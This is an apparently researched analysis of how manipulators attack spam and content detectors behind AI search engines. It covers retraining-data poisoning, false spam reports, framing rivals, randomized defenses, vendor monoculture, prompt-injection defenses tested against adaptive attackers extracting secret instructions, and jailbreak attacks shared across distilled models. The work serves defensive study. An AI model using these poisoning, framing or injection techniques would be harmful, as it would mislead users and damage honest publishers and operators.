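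To test this, Chung and Mok used two machines to attack a system called Autograph, targeting requests for three pages on a university website. They made the task harder by first giving Autograph a list of content from these requests that it must never use as a signature. The attack still produced a harmful signature in at least 8 of 10 rounds for every target and every workable combination of settings, because the list could fail to block fragments of a request. The researchers fed Autograph recorded attack traffic instead of running the system on a live network, so they didn't measure the effect of other suspicious traffic. They expected that an attacker could outweigh that traffic by using more machines.

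They also analyzed eight other systems on paper and traced the weakness to two design choices. First, most of the systems checked only whether a sequence recurred, not how it contributed to an attack. Second, in many of them the feature that made traffic suspicious was unrelated to the feature used in the signature, so an attacker could combine any suspicious behavior with any content they wanted blocked. One system, Vigilante, avoided the problem by replaying each attack in an isolated environment and working out which properties of the input had made it succeed.

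Checking new signatures against a collection of normal traffic is an incomplete safeguard, because an attacker can target content that doesn't exist yet. Many web addresses contain dates or serial numbers, so an attacker can guess next month's addresses and get the system to block them now. The check finds no conflict because nobody has legitimately requested those pages. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok (2007) presented two more advanced attacks that the check can't stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

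### Retraining on flagged pages and user reports

A search engine that retrains its spam detector could also develop an allergy. Suppose the detector weighs phrases the way the early email filter weighed words. The phrase "titanium burrs", which describes a feature of Alder's grinder, appears on 2% of honest pages and on 100 of the 10,000 flagged pages (1%). The phrase's weight is $\ln(0.01/0.02) = -0.69$, which counts in a page's favor because it is negative.

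Birch then publishes 1,000 blatantly manipulative pages that all mention titanium burrs, and the engine flags every one. The phrase now appears on 1,100 of 11,000 flagged pages, or 10%. After retraining, the phrase has a weight of $\ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61$ and counts against every page that contains it, including the magazine's honest test of Alder's grinder. Unlike framing, this attack works even if nobody blames Alder for the planted pages. Deleting those pages wouldn't undo the damage unless the operator also removed them from the training data.

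The attack on future content also works against a defender that learns from attacks. If Birch learns the name of a grinder that Alder will launch next month, Birch can fill spam pages with that name before any honest page uses it. Testing the retrained detector on today's honest pages would reveal nothing wrong.

If the detector is a language model, it might learn to recognize the manipulative instructions instead of the product name beside them, or it might learn both. The worm-filter experiments can't settle which would happen, and outsiders would struggle to predict what a large model will learn from pages they plant.

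User reports are another way for outsiders to influence training. Google (2020), which was then receiving hundreds of spam reports a day, wrote that "we use spam reports only to improve our spam detection algorithms". It said that reports show where its automated systems may be missing spam, and that fixing such a gap usually does more good than acting against a single site. Search Engine Roundtable relays an earlier explanation that Google manually reviews the reports likely to have the most impact and collects most of the others to improve its algorithms over time. Google's current spam-reporting page still says that reports help improve detection, but they can now also lead to manual action.

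Birch could use this channel to report honest pages that resemble Alder's, hoping that the detector learns to flag such pages. Or it could report many pages about expensive products to draw reviewers away from the cheap products whose pages it manipulates. This is the same deception as in the reviewer game, but with reports instead of staged attacks. If a company receives 300 genuine reports a day, 100 false ones would make up a quarter of the total.

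It is unclear whether either would work on Google, which could ignore unreliable reporters or verify a page before learning from it. Google gives no details of how much a report counts. Its spam policies now cover AI answers, so what it learns from reports could affect those answers too. The public evidence shows that outsiders can submit material that Google learns from, but not that anyone has used it to mislead a detector behind an AI search engine. Imitative deception is further from practice, since the results on it come from proofs and simulations.

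Operators can still take simple precautions, such as limiting how many flagged pages from any one site the engine trains on. If the limit in the example were ten and Birch had spread its 1,000 pages over five sites, only 50 would count. The weight of "titanium burrs" would rise to about −0.29, which would still count in favor of pages that use the phrase. Birch would need 100 sites to get the full effect. But the limit would also make the engine slower to learn from real spam campaigns, which also come in bursts from a few sites.

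## When randomizing a defense helps

A manipulator who knows exactly how a fixed detector works can test drafts in private and publish one that passes. If the operator picks the detector or its threshold at random, the manipulator can't be sure a given page will pass, even if they know the odds. But the operator then sometimes uses a rule it considers second-best, so randomizing is worthwhile only under certain conditions.

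### Why no fixed threshold is stable

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study which classifier a defender should use when it can choose any rule. In their model, each message or page comes from a manipulator with a known probability, and otherwise from an honest person who doesn't react to the classifier. The manipulator chooses features by weighing the gain from manipulating against the loss if caught. The defender's payoff is the negative of the manipulator's, minus a penalty for false alarms.

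Suppose product pages come in three styles: mild, bold and blatant. A manipulator earns 10 with a mild page, 14 with a bold page and 20 with a blatant page. A manipulator who gets caught keeps those earnings but loses 20 in future business. One page in five is manipulative, and flagging an honest page costs the operator 10. Of the honest pages, 70% look mild, 20% look bold and 10% look blatant.

| What the operator flags | Manipulator's best style | Operator's average loss per page |
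|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Blatant | 4.00 |
| Only blatant pages | Bold | 3.60 |
| Bold and blatant pages | Mild | 4.40 |
| Every page | Blatant | 8.00 |
| A random mix of the first three rules | All three earn the same | 2.72 |

None of the fixed rules is stable. If the operator flags only blatant pages, for example, manipulators write bold ones, and the operator then wants to flag those instead.

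In the random mix, the operator flags nothing half the time, only blatant pages 30% of the time, and both bold and blatant pages 20% of the time. A bold page therefore has a 20% chance of detection and a blatant one a 50% chance. Once the expected loss from detection is subtracted, every style gives the manipulator a payoff of 10.

These odds follow a simple formula. If $r_i$ is the gain from style $i$, $r_{i-1}$ the gain from the next milder style and $c_d$ the cost of detection, the operator starts flagging at style $i$ with probability

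$$\beta_i = \frac{r_i - r_{i-1}}{c_d}.$$

This is 4/20 for bold pages and 6/20 for blatant ones. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender never needs anything more complicated than a mix of thresholds on the manipulator's gain, and that the formula holds for all but the lowest threshold in the mix.

Manipulators randomize too. In equilibrium, 40% of manipulative pages are mild, 40% bold and 20% blatant. Bold pages are twice as common as blatant ones, just as they are among honest publishers. If manipulators wrote bold pages more often, the operator would gain by flagging every bold page. If they wrote them less often, the harm from false alarms would outweigh the benefit of flagging bold pages. Manipulators therefore imitate honest publishers, but only within the more profitable styles.

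The operator can safely publish these odds, because it loses 2.72 on average whichever style the manipulator picks.

The model assumes that manipulators keep their gains after detection. This assumption is realistic for a page that misleads shoppers for a week before the operator notices it, or for malware in an app store, which is one of the paper's examples. As Dritsoula and colleagues point out, it is wrong for a spam filter that removes a message before anyone reads it. The model also assumes that the cost of detection is the same for every style, and that both sides know all the model's parameters.

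*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) drops several of these assumptions. The defender faces several types of attacker and knows only how common each type is. Gains and losses can depend on the attack in any way, so an attacker may earn nothing if caught. Equilibria still exist only in mixed strategies, and the defender's equilibrium strategy still minimizes its worst-case average loss.

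Under such a policy, the operator assigns each possible page a probability of detection. Each decision then needs only one random number between 0 and 1, and the operator flags the page if its probability is at least that number. Roussillon and Loiseau also show how to learn nearly optimal probabilities from labeled examples, without knowing in advance what honest data look like. But they still assume that, apart from false alarms, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

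### Mixing two detectors

In practice, an operator may have only a couple of trained detectors to choose from. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) studies an attacker who observes a defender's decisions and builds a copy of the detector. It proves that if the defender can efficiently learn a detector from data, an attacker can efficiently copy it to any desired accuracy.

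Switching between two detectors at random limits how accurately an attacker can copy the defense. If the detectors disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs and the defender uses the first with probability $p$, the best copy has an error rate of $\Delta \min(p, 1-p)$. If they disagree on 10% of pages and the defender uses each half the time, the best copy is wrong on 5% of pages.

The defender also cares about its own errors, and one detector is usually more accurate than the other. Vorobeychik and Li show that a defender who cares equally about accuracy and misleading the attacker should mix the detectors evenly if their rate of disagreement exceeds the difference between their error rates, and otherwise always use the more accurate one. An uneven split, such as 70–30, is never the only best choice. In their spam experiments, the benefit of mixing faded as the detectors were trained on more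 data, since two accurate detectors rarely disagree.

A detector that is hard to copy can still be easy to fool. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study attackers who make small changes to inputs such as images and incur a penalty for each change. The best attack moves only inputs close to the classifier's boundary. The best classifier against that attack changes its answers near the boundary, so a different attack becomes best. They prove that this cycle never ends, so no deterministic classifier is best against every attack, and that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower worst-case risk.

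They then built a mixture of two image classifiers that got 55% of images right under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks. But in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag broke the defense by large margins, using an attack designed for random mixtures.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, later worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. A classifier's adversarial risk, $\eta$, is the share of inputs it gets wrong when an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each. For an input $z$, let $S_1(z)$ and $S_2(z)$ be the sets of allowed changes that fool the first and second classifier. Mixing helps on inputs in the region

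$$R_1 = \{z : S_1(z) \neq \varnothing,\; S_2(z) \neq \varnothing,\; S_1(z) \cap S_2(z) = \varnothing\}.$$

These are inputs on which an attacker can fool either classifier, but can't fool both with the same change. The attacker has to guess which classifier will see the input, and an even mix makes the guess wrong half the time. The mix beats the better classifier if and only if

$$P(z \in R_1) > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|,$$

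and its risk is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P(z \in R_1))$. If the condition fails, the defender should use the better classifier alone.

The table shows an invented example with 100 manipulative pages and two detectors, A and B.

| What the manipulator can do with a page | Pages | Pass A alone | Pass B alone | Pass an even mix, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool either detector, but only with different wordings | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
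| Fool both with one wording | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fool only A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Fool only B | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 44 | 30 | 40 | 25 |

The first row contains 20% of pages, which is more than the 10-point gap between the detectors' risks, so mixing helps. If the row contained only 5% and the two risks stayed the same, 32.5 pages would pass the mix on average, and the operator would do better with A alone.

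The earlier defense was weak because Pinot and colleagues had paired a fairly robust classifier with one that attackers could fool on every input, which made the gap between the two classifiers' risks very large.

The condition is hard to meet in practice because an attack that fools one classifier often fools others. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) shows how an attacker can respond to a defender that mixes classifiers. If no single change fools all the classifiers, the best attack is also a random mix of changes. But in the paper's experiments, a single change often fooled them all.

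Even when mixing works, it may mostly just save computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four image classifiers specifically for mixing. Choosing one of them at random for each image gave 52.1% accuracy under attack, up from 48.7% for a single classifier. A deterministic ensemble that ran four classifiers on every image and combined their outputs did equally well, but needed four times as much computation.

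### When a fixed rule does as well

The operator in the example could also run both detectors on every page. If it flags every page that either detector marks as manipulative, only 6 manipulative pages get through, because a manipulator needs one wording that gets past both. If it flags only the pages that both detectors mark, 44 get through. The random mix lets through 25, the average of 6 and 44.

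The same is true of honest pages that the operator flags by mistake. The stricter rule produces more of these errors than the mix, and the more lenient rule produces fewer, but their average equals the mix's rate. So at least one of the two fixed rules produces no more errors in total than the mix.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. For any randomized classifier with two possible outputs, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack. That classifier may not be one of those in the mix, just as neither A nor B alone does as well as the mix in the example. Randomizing can therefore do better than any single detector in a given set, even though a suitable deterministic combination of them would do at least as well as randomizing.

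This result differs from the example with three styles of page, where the random policy beat every fixed rule, because the manipulators have different goals. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues count only whether an attack succeeds, while the manipulators in that example earn more from bolder text and weigh the extra gain against the risk of being caught. A fixed rule makes each style either completely safe or certain to be caught, so manipulators choose the most profitable safe one. A random rule can make the risk rise with the gain. Pinot and colleagues similarly penalize their attacker for each change, which is one reason their result favors randomizing.

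An operator that can adjust the size of its penalties could achieve the same effect without randomizing. It could flag every bold page with a penalty of only 4 and every blatant page with a penalty of 10. These equal the expected penalties under the random policy, so a manipulator who cares only about averages would respond the same way. If the harm to wrongly flagged publishers shrinks in proportion, the operator's average loss is again 2.72.

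The theorem about deterministic classifiers also covers only two outputs, but search engines may choose among several responses, such as leaving a page alone, discounting it or removing it. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, find that randomizing can matter a great deal when there are more than two classes.

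### Trying again

Text that passes a random defense half the time will pass at least once in five independent tries with probability $1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$. How much this helps a manipulator depends on what a single success achieves. If the engine makes a fresh draw each time it reads Alder's page, the text influences about half of the answers, and asking again doesn't raise that share. But if one success has a lasting effect, for instance because an assistant saves the planted instruction to memory, a manipulator with five tries does nearly as well as if there were no defense.

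The operator could instead make one draw and keep it, by computing the draw from a secret key and the page's address. Rereading the page then always gives the same result. A manipulator can get around this by publishing copies at new addresses, unless the operator makes one draw for the whole site. The table shows the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

| How the operator draws | Five readings of one page | Five pages on one site | Five sites |
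|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw per reading | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| One draw per page | 50% | 97% | 97% |
| One draw per site | 50% | 50% | 97% |

The best basis for the draw is something expensive to replace. Suppose a lasting success is worth 20 sales, so each attempt earns 10 on average. Trying again is then worthwhile as long as an attempt costs less than 10 sales. That is true of a new page that costs the equivalent of 2 sales, but not of a new site that costs 10, plus 2 for the text.

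If the operator keeps one draw per site, it in effect gives up randomness on that site. A page that gets past the detector will keep getting past it, and the site's owner can keep editing other pages against the same detector. With fresh draws, the engine may later catch a page that got through at first.

Operators can also limit what manipulators learn from each attempt, for example by delaying the consequences or applying them in batches. If a manipulator has to wait a month for each result, five attempts in a row take five months. But the manipulator can still try five sites at once. Honest publishers also have to wait, as site owners did when Google refreshed Penguin's list only periodically.

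Hiding results doesn't keep the odds secret for long either. If the defense makes a fresh random draw each time, 100 independent tests are enough to estimate a pass rate of one half to within about 10 percentage points. A random defense should therefore still work when manipulators know the odds. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý et al., 2014) analyzes such a defense with data from a network intrusion detector. Lisý and colleagues found that random thresholds led rational attackers to design less efficient attacks, which substantially lowered the defender's expected loss, even when attackers could respond to the published odds.

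### Random prompts and adaptive attackers

Developers can also randomize the prompt that a language model receives. Applications often put markers around outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. If the markers never change, an attacker can learn them and write text that appears to end the marked passage, so that the model treats what follows as coming from the application.

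In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) therefore choose a new pair of markers at random from a long list for each request. They tested this with 1,200 prompt injections, each tried five times on four models. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.

Their formula for the success rate shows how little of the remaining risk comes from guessing. With $n$ pairs of markers, an attacker who knows the list succeeds with probability

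$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{P},$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess. With 100 pairs and a $\bar{P}$ of 5%, the total is 5.95%. An infinitely long list would lower it only to 5%, because the model sometimes obeys planted instructions even when the markers are intact. At 5.95% per attempt, an attacker who can make independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding within 12.

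It is also unclear how much of the protection came from randomness. Long markers with explicit labels worked better than short symbols. The wording of the instruction to the model mattered even more. In one test on GPT-3.5, the success rate ranged from 21% to 95% across five wordings with the same list of markers. The attacks came from a fixed collection, and Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. Random markers also do nothing against a false product description that contains no instructions.

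Adaptive attackers can defeat defenses that do well against a fixed set of attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested nine configurations, including one with no defense. None relied on randomness. The researchers put three secrets in a model's instructions and had a second model try to extract them. The second model made ten attempts per round, kept the most successful ones and revised them.

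Most of the defenses still looked strong after 25 rounds, but the attacker eventually defeated all five that relied on filtering inputs or instructing the model to protect itself. The first fell after 39 rounds and the last after 277. Fixed markers lasted 84 rounds. With all five combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but only small fragments of the instructions.

The best defense was a simple deterministic program that blocked any reply containing text from the secret instructions. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks on configurations that included it. However, the program and the scoring both checked for exact text, so neither would have detected a secret that the model had paraphrased or encoded. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

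The success of this filter doesn't carry over easily to content manipulation, because a developer can list the secrets a model must not reveal, but a search engine has no list of the undeserved recommendations it might make. The test also doesn't show how random markers would do against the same attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, likewise found that adaptive attackers got past most of the published defenses it examined, even though many had done well in their original tests.

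### Random penalties and framing

Randomizing the detector does little to protect Alder from being framed by Birch, because Birch wants the detector to find the text. Suppose the operator chooses with equal probability between a detector that catches 70% of ordinary manipulation and one that catches 30%, for an average of 50%. If the two catch 97% and 93% of blatant text, then blatant text from Birch has a 95% chance of being detected on average, and at least a 93% chance whichever detector the operator picks.

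The operator could randomize the penalty instead. In the framing example, an average penalty of $P$ gave Birch an expected payoff of $0.228P - 0.65$, or 1.40 at a penalty of 9. If the operator flips a coin and imposes either 18 or nothing, the average penalty is still 9, so a risk-neutral framer, who cares only about average payoffs, still expects 1.40. The average payoff from self-promotion also stays at zero.

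Framers can retry too, and this makes the coin flip worse than the fixed penalty. Suppose the operator penalizes a seller at most once and flips a new coin for each detection. With a fixed penalty of 9, Birch's first attempt has a 76% chance of success, and a second would lower Birch's expected payoff. With the coin flip, each attempt has only a 38% chance, but a success costs Alder 18. Birch's best plan is then to plant text three times, for an expected payoff of 2.16. Flipping the coin only once per seller would remove the gain from retrying, but framing would still earn Birch 1.40.

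Random penalties could help if self-promoters dislike risk. Suppose a seller considers a loss of 18 sales three times as bad as a loss of 9, perhaps because it might have to close. A one-in-three chance of losing 18 then deters it as much as a certain loss of 9, although the average penalty is only 6. If Birch is risk-neutral and makes one attempt, the random penalty reduces its payoff from framing Alder from 1.40 to 0.72, but framing is still profitable.

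Spammers are probably less cautious than an established shop. Someone with a thousand sites can treat penalties as a predictable cost, and a seller who can replace a site for 10 sales will abandon it rather than accept a penalty of 18. The coin flip therefore costs that seller 5 on average, while a fixed penalty would have cost 9, so self-promotion earns 2 instead of nothing. Large random penalties would deter cautious sellers the most and have less effect on those with disposable sites.

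Random penalties would also be unfair. If two magazines make the same mistake, one might vanish from the answers while the other stays, and chance would be the only reason the operator could give. Two equally innocent sellers who were framed could suffer very different losses. Publishers would also find it harder to learn from penalties, because a page that broke the rules might escape one.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) argues that in critical decisions a classifier should always give the same input the same label. Its method for making a random classifier do this is to draw the random numbers in advance, run the classifier once with each, and return the majority label. With enough draws, the fixed classifier very probably has an adversarial loss close to that of the random one. A publisher can then at least expect the same decision every time for the same page.

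Random inspections are easier to justify than random penalties. If an operator checks one page in five at random and applies the same rule to each, every publisher faces the same odds of inspection, and publishers caught committing the same violation can expect the same treatment.

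## Whether different defenses at different vendors help

Shoppers can ask several AI search engines the same question about coffee grinders, and Alder wants every engine to recommend its product. An engine that picks its detector at random makes manipulators guess which one they will face. When each vendor instead runs a single detector that differs from the others, manipulators know which one they will face, but they may have to write a separate text for each vendor.

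### The price of a separate text for each vendor

Suppose a manipulator can earn 10 from four equally large vendors, or 2.5 from each, and a text that gets past a detector costs 2 to develop. If one text works on all four vendors, the manipulator nets 8. If each vendor needs its own text, the four texts cost 8 and the manipulator nets 2. If each text costs 3, attacking a weakness all four vendors share still nets 7, but separate attacks lose money because each brings in only 2.5.

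A vulnerability monoculture exists when one attack works on many systems because they share the same weaknesses. The example suggests that vendors should avoid one, but it also shows that diversity alone does little. The manipulator can put several texts on one web page, so it doesn't need four websites or four forum accounts. Diversity multiplies the cost of an attack by at most the number of vendors, and by less if a text written for one vendor is easy to adapt for the next. If a language model can write each text for 0.1, attacking all four vendors with separate texts earns the manipulator 9.6, compared with 9.9 for one shared text. Different detectors therefore help most when each is already hard to fool.

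A manipulator who packs several texts onto one page takes a risk, because a text that evades one vendor's detector may trigger another's.

The vendors' sizes matter too. If one vendor is worth 7 and the other three are worth 1 each, a manipulator who pays 3 per text can write one for the large vendor, earn 4 and ignore the rest. Diversity then protects only the small vendors.

### Counting the attacks that break a group of models

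In practice, some attacks will work on several systems and others on only one. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose measuring shared weakness by counting how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of models. They define the group's systemic adversarial robustness as this count divided by the number of models.

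Let the group have $M$ models, and let $B(a)$ be the set of models that attack $a$ breaks. To break at least a share $1-\delta$ of the group, the attacker needs permitted attacks $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with

$$|B(a_1) \cup \dots \cup B(a_n)| \ge (1-\delta)M.$$

The measure is the smallest $n$ for which this is possible, divided by $M$. If no selection of attacks breaks enough models, the measure is 1. For the four vendors and $\delta = 0$, it is 0.25 when one text fools all of them and 1 when fooling each one takes a different text.

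Researchers usually report how often attacks succeed against each model, but those rates can completely hide whether the models share weaknesses. If a manipulator has four texts and each of four vendors' detectors falls for exactly one, the average success rate is 25%, whether they fall for different texts or the same one. If the detectors become more alike without becoming weaker, the average stays at 25%, but the number of texts the manipulator needs to fool them all can drop from four to one.

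Finding the smallest selection is a version of the set cover problem. Each attack covers the models it breaks, and the goal is to cover enough models with as few attacks as possible. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy method. It searches for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, then repeats the search on the remaining models until it has covered enough.

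The greedy method can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose attack X breaks models 1, 2 and 3, attack Y breaks models 4, 5 and 6, and attack Z breaks models 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method picks Z first because it breaks the most models, but still needs X for model 3 and Y for model 6, so it uses three attacks when X and Y would have been enough. If every search finds an attack that breaks at least a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best attack would break, the greedy count is at most $1 + \ln(\tau)/\alpha$ times the true minimum, where $\tau$ is the number of models to cover. For eight models and a perfect search, this limit is about three times the minimum. But nobody can observe $\alpha$, and a weak search may overlook attacks, so a cleverer attacker might need far fewer than the method reports.

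The researchers first tried the measure on small classifiers that read handwritten digits. When the attacker could alter each image only slightly, 20 classifiers with varied designs and training took more attacks to break than 20 that differed only in their random starting values. The researchers then trained the varied group on 240,000 images that a single "teacher" model had labeled. After this training, breaking 85% of the group took substantially fewer attacks, although the success rate against individual classifiers hardly changed.

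Developers often train a language model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. To test whether distillation spreads weaknesses, the researchers looked for additions to requests for harmful content that would get the requests past the models. One group had six models, five from the Qwen family, and another had eight models from five developers. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to break every model in each group.

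| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Training a separate group of ten small models on DeepSeek-R1's answers lowered their systemic robustness at 85% coverage by 15.0% and their individual robustness by 5.3%.

A common teacher may well make models fail together, but these comparisons don't isolate its effect. The individual language models also got weaker, and weaker models are easier to break as a group even if they are no more alike than before. When the search couldn't break enough models, the researchers counted one attack per model, so the average number of attacks also falls if attacks succeed more often. They compared each group with its own earlier state, not with models that had each learned from a different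 teacher. The attacks also relied on access to the models' internal calculations, which someone planting text for a commercial search engine doesn't have.

The last few models took the most effort. Breaking half of the eight original models took about two attacks on average, compared with 5.4 for all eight. If search engines behave similarly, a manipulator can reach half the market with well under half the effort needed to reach all of it.

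### The argument over monoculture

Computer-security experts worried about monoculture long before language models. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), they blamed the company's operating-system monopoly and complex code for the internet's frailty. In March 2006, Microsoft announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resilient to viruses and worms. Geer felt vindicated but thought the risks of Microsoft's near-monopoly remained. Scrambling adds variety within one vendor's product, so customers can get it without switching vendors.

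In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared tool can do harm even without an attacker. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe the model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Two firms take turns hiring one candidate each, and each firm can rank the candidates with its own tool or with a more accurate common one. The common tool can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, but the firms hire worse candidates on average when both use it, because they then work from the same mistakes and lose the chance for one firm to spot a good candidate whom the other has overlooked.

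Hedden and Raghavan nevertheless think that critics of monoculture overstate their case. Critics fear that a person rejected by one algorithm won't find a job anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the number of algorithms, so just as many people end up without a job. This answer doesn't carry over well to search engines, because a person usually holds only one job, but four engines can all recommend the same grinder or all drop the same magazine. Hedden and Raghavan concede that monoculture would probably exclude more people in such cases, and give film awards as an example.

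They also discuss gaming, which is closer to content manipulation. A trick raises the score on one test a lot, while real improvement raises every score a little. Suppose a trick adds 8 points on one test, and writing a better page adds 3 points on each of four tests. If all four vendors use the same test, the trick adds 8 points everywhere and beats the better page. If they use different tests, the trick still adds 8 points at one vendor, which may make it worthwhile. But if they all use the average of the four tests, the trick adds only 2 points and the better page adds 3.

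A monoculture can therefore be hard to game if the common tool combines several different tools. In the market with one large vendor, a combined tool would do better than separate detectors. If all vendors ignored text flagged by any of four detectors, getting past them would cost the manipulator 12, more than the whole market is worth. With separate detectors, the manipulator earned 4 from the large vendor alone. However, rival companies would have to share their detectors, and a publisher would lose its place at all four vendors after a false alarm. Hedden and Raghavan say it is unclear whether combining tools is feasible.

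In their hiring simulations, which have no attackers, a combined tool led to the best hires, separate tools came close, and an ordinary shared tool did worse. They also prove that if everyone always picks what currently looks best, separate groups of decision-makers are more likely to find the best option in the long run than one group that shares all its information. If one engine stops recommending a new grinder too early, another may still recommend it.

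The debate assumes that we can measure how alike models are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that this measurement depends on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models. If two models each get 80% of questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong on 68% of questions. But if a fifth of the questions are too hard for any model and the rest are easy enough for every model, the two match on every question, even if neither has learned anything from the other.

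Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The models agreed much more than expected when the researchers accounted for the models' abilities but not for the difficulty of the questions. Much of this excess agreement disappeared when they also accounted for difficulty, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

The results also depended on which models were compared. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, because any question they all failed looked hard. Their similarity became visible only after the researchers added models from other companies. In another collection, of 451 mostly open models, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers better than their strengths in different subjects, so the researchers concluded that this collection had some real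 monoculture. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement, and recommended checking results against several baselines.

Why four detectors miss the same text makes no difference to a manipulator. Researchers can count attacks without choosing a baseline, although the count still depends on which models and attacks they include. The baseline does matter to vendors looking for a remedy. Different training should help if their detectors fail together because they learned from the same teacher. But if the detectors fail because a sober but false product description is hard for anyone to recognize, adding a fifth probably won't help.

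### What each vendor would choose

Each vendor chooses a defense to protect itself, and its choice can help or hurt the others. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) studies defenders who guard their own targets against one attacker. The attacker sees how well each target is guarded and attacks the weakest.

In their simplest model, each defender has one target. Take four vendors who would each lose 10 from a successful attack and can each buy full protection for 4. If all are equally but incompletely protected, any vendor can escape by adding slightly more protection, because the attacker then goes elsewhere. The others have the same incentive, so the only equilibrium is full protection for everyone, at a total cost of 16. Without any protection, the attacker would hit one vendor and the total loss would be 10. In this model the waste can grow with the number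 of defenders, but in a more general version it stays within a fixed factor.

Having several defenders also undermines the usual assumption that an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers. Two unprotected vendors could each assume that the attacker will pick the other and so see no reason to protect themselves, although one of them must be wrong.

Content manipulators can often attack many vendors at once, so the effect of a defense depends on what limits them. If Alder has time to tune only one text and each vendor needs its own, a better detector at one vendor sends Alder to another. If the vendors share a weakness that one text can exploit, fixing it at some vendors can protect the rest. When the text costs 3 to develop and each vendor is worth 2.5, developing it earns Alder 2 while two vendors are still vulnerable. Once three of the four have fixed the weakness, the text would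 bring in only 2.5, so Alder doesn't develop it. The remaining vendor is protected without fixing anything, which gives every vendor a reason to wait for the others. Lou and colleagues likewise found that defenders could spend too little when damage spread easily from one target to another.

Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, point out that in such models a slight error about the attacker's payoffs can dramatically change the equilibrium and the defenders' payoffs. They construct approximate equilibria that withstand small errors, and find that these can also leave the defenders much better off.

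Vendors may also converge on the same tool. Suppose two vendors can each replace their own detector with a common one that catches more ordinary spam, which reduces the adopting vendor's losses by 3. If both adopt it, manipulators find it worthwhile to develop a special attack, which increases each vendor's losses by 2. Each vendor gains by adopting the common detector, whatever the other does. But the second vendor to adopt it gains only 1 and makes the first lose 2, so their combined gain falls from 3 to 2.

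If each vendor lost more than 3 to the special attack, the last vendor would keep its own detector. A vendor with a different detector escapes the common attack, so it has some reason to keep that detector even if it is slightly worse. But a vendor can measure how much ordinary spam a detector catches before buying it, while a shared weakness may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

### Sharing examples without sharing mistakes

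A vendor that discovers a new kind of planted text could send examples to the others. This would help them recognize it, but vendors that learn from the same examples may also miss the same attacks.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study how likely several classifiers are to get the same case wrong. If each learns from its own independent data and errs on a case with probability $q$, all $k$ of them err with probability $q^k$. Four such detectors that each miss a text 10% of the time would all miss it once in 10,000 times. When they learn from the same data, this protection can vanish, because no detector can learn about a kind of text that is missing from the data. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the joint failure rate to $\gamma$ takes more data than ordinary learning, by a factor that grows with $\log(1/\gamma)$.

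Other failures come from chance in the training process, such as random starting values, and training several detectors on the same data can then help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods whose verdict on a given case rarely depends on which sample of data they received. Let $\rho$ be the largest chance that a new sample changes the verdict when the random values stay the same. If $q$ is below one half, then for at least a share $1-\sqrt{\rho}$ of samples, all $k$ detectors err with probability at most

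$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k.$$

With $q$ at 5% and $\rho$ at 1%, four detectors would all miss the text at most 0.16% of the time, for at least 90% of samples. But training methods this stable need a lot of data, and giving each detector its own share of the data is usually more efficient.

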